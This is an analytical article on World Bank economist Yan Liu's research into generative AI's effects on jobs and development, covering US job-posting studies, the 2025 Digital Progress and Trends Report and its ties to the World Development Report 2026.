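The estimate depends heavily on the comparison. Liu and her co-authors found a fall of 23 percent with only basic controls, 18 percent after accounting for changes in each industry and state, and 12 percent when they also compared occupations with similar exposure. In the estimates without that last step, postings for the replaceable occupations had already begun to fall before ChatGPT came out. The gap also opened within months of the release, when few companies could have reorganized their work around AI. Liu and her co-authors point to ChatGPT's rapid spread and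 to employers' ability to cut hiring faster than staff. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom may also have hit the replaceable occupations harder.

Other economists have found similar timing problems in Lightcast's data. Audoly, Guerin and Topa found in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, that postings for exposed occupations began to fall behind before ChatGPT and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso's *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (2026) found a relative fall of 8.6 percent in postings for the most exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. But the larger fall in junior postings had begun in 2021–22, and they could explain it by whether people can do the jobs from home. This weakens another of Liu, Wang and Yu's findings, that losses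 were especially large in jobs that require little experience.

The posting study also only partly fits the idea of de-professionalization, because the losses so far look more clerical than professional. Professional services are in the model's high-skill sector, but administrative support, which had the largest losses, is in the low-skill sector. In the first year, postings requiring only a high school diploma fell by 12 percent and those requiring a college degree fell by 6 percent, while those requiring an advanced degree rose by 5 percent.

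Whether demand can keep up with productivity is still open. A footnote in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Stanford study of American payrolls, makes the same point as Liu's equation: higher productivity can reduce or increase employment, depending partly on how demand responds. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that AI reduced demand for exposed occupations, but that firms using it became more productive and hired more, which offset most of the loss. Some of that growth may have come at the expense of competitors, so the offset could be smaller for the whole economy. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found no fall in total postings in industries or firms that used more AI, though they did not look at single occupations. (This is Jessica Liu, not Yan Liu.)

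### Which jobs are exposed in poorer countries

None of these American studies tests what Liu expects in developing countries. The closest comparison is *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint study by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank. The ILO says it covers 135 countries and about two-thirds of the world's workers. The study estimated that about 32 percent of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to generative AI, compared with 15 percent in low-income ones. These figures include any job AI could affect, so they don't measure how many will disappear.

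Most of the difference comes from jobs that AI could automate. The share of jobs in which AI could help workers varies less across countries. But in poor countries, the workers whose jobs AI could automate usually have internet access already, while many of those it could help do not. Gmyrek and his co-authors conclude that job losses may come before productivity gains. This complicates Liu's advice, because a country that lets AI spread only through its existing internet connections may get the losses first.

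They also warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which countries lose clerical jobs before many people can move up through them. Such jobs helped many women into paid work in today's rich countries. Like Liu, they compare the danger to premature de-industrialization, but they focus mainly on office clerks, while her model covers finance, software and professional services.

Surveys of workers' skills show that people in developing countries do much less analytical work than people with the same job titles in rich countries. Standard exposure measures therefore overstate what AI can do there, and its effects may be smaller than those measures suggest. Liu's industry figures have a similar weakness, because she calculated exposure from the mix of occupations in American industries.

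## What has Yan Liu contributed to the World Bank's reports on AI?

Liu's warning about skilled jobs appears again in the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (November 2025). She wrote or co-wrote more of its chapters than anyone else and led its team, as she had for the 2023 edition. She was also on the core team of the *World Development Report 2026* (2026), but its credits do not show which parts are hers.

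### Who wrote the 2025 report

Liu was the sole author of the conclusion and of the computing power chapter, to which Hans Christian Boy contributed. She wrote the opening chapter with Sharada Srinivasan, the skills chapter with Saloni Khurana and Juan Porras, and the overview with Qiang, who again supervised the work. He Wang wrote the training data chapter with input from Liu, and Khurana wrote the internet access chapter. The sixth member of the core team, Antonio Martins Neto, summarized the case studies.

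The external reviewer was Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. Liu's conclusion draws on his work several times, for example on taxing the profits of digital monopolies. Nine people inside the Bank also reviewed the report. The chapters Liu wrote alone went through the same review and came out in the Bank's name, so they are not simply her personal opinions, but they are a better guide to her thinking than the rest of the report.

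### The four foundations and small AI

The team built the report around four things a country needs in order to benefit from AI, which they called the "4Cs":

- Connectivity is internet access, along with the electricity and devices it requires.
- Compute is the ability to store, process and transfer data at scale.
- Context is data, models and applications that suit a country's languages and institutions.
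- Competency is digital skills, from sending email to building AI models.

In 2024, 93 percent of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 27 percent in low-income countries. About 66 percent of people in high-income countries had basic digital skills in 2023, compared with fewer than 5 percent in low-income countries, though the low-income figure comes from only five countries.

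For places that lack much of this, the team recommended "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work on everyday devices. One is Farmer.Chat, a chatbot that advises farmers on crops and pests. In 2026 the World Bank used a broader definition that includes small models and tools built for one task, but also large models in distant data centers, possibly abroad, that people reach by text message or phone call.

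The results so far are promising but uneven. In Ghana, a text-message mathematics tutor called Rori gave students nearly a year's worth of learning in eight months for about $5 each. In Kenya, an AI adviser on WhatsApp helped only small businesses that were already doing well.

### Liu's chapter on computing power

In June 2025, high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's capacity in co-location data centers, which rent space to other companies. Upper-middle-income countries had 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. These figures leave out the data centers that companies such as Google and Amazon build for themselves, so the real gap is probably wider. Liu called her findings on computing power "just indicative" because companies and governments keep much of the information secret.

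A country does not need its own data centers to use AI, because companies can rent storage and processing power abroad through cloud computing. Liu described compute as the most traded of the four foundations. The United States accounted for 87 percent of the world's cloud exports. The report's summary dates this figure to 2023, but Liu's chapter takes it from company accounts for 2016 to 2021.

About 84 percent of American cloud exports went to other high-income countries in 2023, 14 percent to upper-middle-income countries, 2 percent to lower-middle-income countries and almost nothing to low-income ones. These shares are uncertain because they come from trade statistics that may be incomplete. The statistics put total exports at only $8.3 billion, about 4 percent of the revenue of the three big cloud providers. Liu warned that this total could be far too low, partly because the statistics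 may miss sales through foreign subsidiaries.

Liu concluded that a data center makes sense for a developing country only with cheap and reliable electricity, good internet connections and enough local customers. Data centers can bring jobs and taxes, and they keep sensitive data under local law. In Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster, the industry directly employed nearly 15,000 people in 2018 and generated about $600 million in state and local taxes, according to a regional technology association. But data centers compete with homes and other businesses for electricity and land, and Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have paused construction at some point.

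She also doubted that subsidies would solve the problem for long. South Korea has given start-ups vouchers worth up to $33,000 for cloud computing. Vouchers help recipients but do not increase the supply of chips. Strict eligibility rules also tend to favor start-ups and universities that already have some access to computing power. In developing countries, free credits from cloud companies often go unused because too few people know how to set up and run the systems. Governments there may get more from training engineers than from paying for computing time.

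### Advice by level of readiness

In her conclusion, Liu sorted countries by their readiness for AI, using an index from the British news organization Tortoise Media. The index measures both the total size of a country's AI capacity and its capacity relative to population. China and the United States lead on size, while Israel, Singapore and Switzerland do well for their population. Her main recommendations were:

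| | Low readiness | Medium readiness | High readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Use existing AI | Also adapt it | Also invent new AI |
| Connectivity | Electricity for all, affordable broadband, access to devices | Faster broadband, exports of digital goods and services | Faster broadband, support for local digital firms |
| Compute | Mostly cloud services and foreign data centers | Domestic data centers, or regional ones for small countries | AI data centers, supercomputers and advanced chips |
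| Context | Translation, existing models, better official statistics | Open models adapted to local needs, local data in some fields | Local data in all major fields, advanced domestic models |
| Competency | Basic and intermediate digital skills | Intermediate and advanced skills | AI specialists and leading researchers |

Small countries can also set up a "data embassy", a data center abroad that remains under their own law. Estonia opened one in Luxembourg in 2017.

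Liu called investment in the four foundations "largely no-regret", because countries need them for other digital technology even if AI disappoints. This argument is convincing for electricity, broadband and basic skills, but less so for AI data centers, since their chips need frequent replacement and Liu herself warned that premature investment could take money from more important things.

The conclusion also deals with AI safety. Liu called misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people intended, a "key concern", and she listed cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the other major risks. She advised developing countries to follow existing international standards, set up systems for reporting incidents, and hold those who use AI in critical sectors accountable, but she did not think they necessarily needed new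 safety laws. This advice is realistic for governments with few specialists, but it gives them little influence over how foreign companies train the models.

### The ninefold rise in vacancies

Job vacancies for workers with generative AI skills rose ninefold worldwide, but the 2025 report is inconsistent about the period. It is 2022 to 2024 in the summary, but 2021 to 2024 in the skills chapter's key messages and main text. The 2022 start is probably a mistake, because the skills chapter contains the underlying data and the World Bank also uses 2021 to 2024 in its factsheet.

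The rise started from a very low level, and these vacancies still made up only 0.2 percent of online job postings in 2024. Some of the growth was inevitable, because Khurana, Liu and Porras identified the vacancies by searching for terms that included "ChatGPT" and "Google Bard", products that did not exist in 2021.

Vacancies for other AI skills grew by 16 percent in upper-middle-income countries between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2 percent in high-income ones. But Brazil's nearly tripled to about 56,000, a larger increase in number than the whole upper-middle-income group's. Vacancies in the rest of the group must therefore have fallen, at least in the available data, which hardly cover China.

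The chapter also cites *Click, Code, Earn* (2025), a paper on pay that Liu wrote with Martins Neto, Khurana and Porras. They found that skills in developing generative AI were associated with 7 to 9 percent higher wages in technical jobs, and skills in using it with 25 to 36 percent higher wages in other office jobs. Some of this difference may reflect better employers or more able workers. New occupations such as prompt engineer were also small, with only a few thousand jobs worldwide.

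### The World Development Report 2026

Liu was one of 13 members of the core team for the 2026 *World Development Report*, the Bank's annual flagship report. That edition, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, is about AI in developing countries. Its director was Gaurav Nayyar, an internal reviewer of the 2025 report. The core team also included Shu Yu, Liu's co-author on American job postings. Jingyun Huang, who worked on the 2025 traffic study, was a research assistant.

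The acknowledgments credit several boxes and short features to named writers, and Liu is not one of them. They do not list who wrote the chapters, so there is no basis for crediting any chapter to her.

Her research is easier to trace in the overview, which gives the same figures for ChatGPT use by income group in April 2025 as Liu, Huang and Wang. It also says middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That figure probably comes from the traffic estimates that Semrush later revised.

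The overview also cites "Liu and Wang 2026" under a chart of how many jobs AI could affect in each income group. Liu and He Wang's 2026 article in *World Development* is about the use of AI, so the citation may refer to another work.

Qiang and Liu said in the overview of the 2025 report that their work was meant to inform the 2026 report. The two reports give similar advice. Liu's table moves from adopting AI to adapting it and then innovating, while the 2026 team recommended that countries "adopt and adapt, then advance". The credits do not show whether the 2026 recommendation came from Liu.

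### More to gain and less to fear?

In the foreword to the 2026 report, the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes that developing economies have "more to gain—and less to fear" from AI than richer ones. His claim sounds much more hopeful than Liu's research.

The argument for "less to fear" is that AI could automate a smaller share of jobs in low- and middle-income countries. Gill puts that share at less than a tenth, compared with more than a third in high-income countries. The overview puts it at 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income countries and only 14.2 percent in high-income ones. Gill's figure for high-income countries is close to the estimate by Gmyrek and his co-authors of all jobs exposed to AI, so it may include jobs that AI would only help people do.

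Both sets of figures cover jobs that exist today, but Liu worries mainly about jobs that developing countries have yet to create. A country where most people are farmers or shopkeepers has few accounting jobs to lose to AI, but AI may also prevent it from ever having many. She repeated this warning in the conclusion to the 2025 report.

Gill shares some of this concern. He writes that AI could close off "a promising route to middle-class employment" by threatening call centers and entry-level jobs in software, finance and business services. The overview reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries through one large freelance platform fell by 39 percent in 2025, though it calls the wider evidence mixed. The 2026 team treated this as one risk of a promising technology, while it is the central prediction of Liu's own paper.

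In the most optimistic scenario in the 2026 overview, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. The claim that poorer countries have "more to gain" therefore does not hold for economic growth. It makes more sense for public services, because a tool that helps a nurse read a scan matters most where there are few doctors. Liu also expected AI to widen the income gap between countries and pointed out that no global institution redistributes income on a large scale.

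Liu's view of how AI will affect growth needs some updating. In the opening chapter of the 2025 report, she and Srinivasan expected only modest gains in the short term, and even smaller ones in poorer countries. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise American GDP by about 1 percent over a decade. One reason they gave for expecting modest gains was that AI tools lacked logical reasoning, which is no longer true. According to the 2026 overview, AI had already overtaken people on PhD-level science questions by 2024. Their other reasons, such as poor infrastructure and a lack of digital skills, still apply.

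The 2026 team also had better evidence on businesses. According to the 2025 report, 8 percent of firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used AI in 2023, and the share was lower in developing countries. A new World Bank survey found that about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only registered firms with at least five workers, and more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

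Both reports urge governments to act quickly, but for different reasons. Liu described a race in which developing countries compete with each other as well as with rich ones, especially for exports. The 2026 team focused more on health care, schools, farming and small businesses, where countries can all benefit at the same time.
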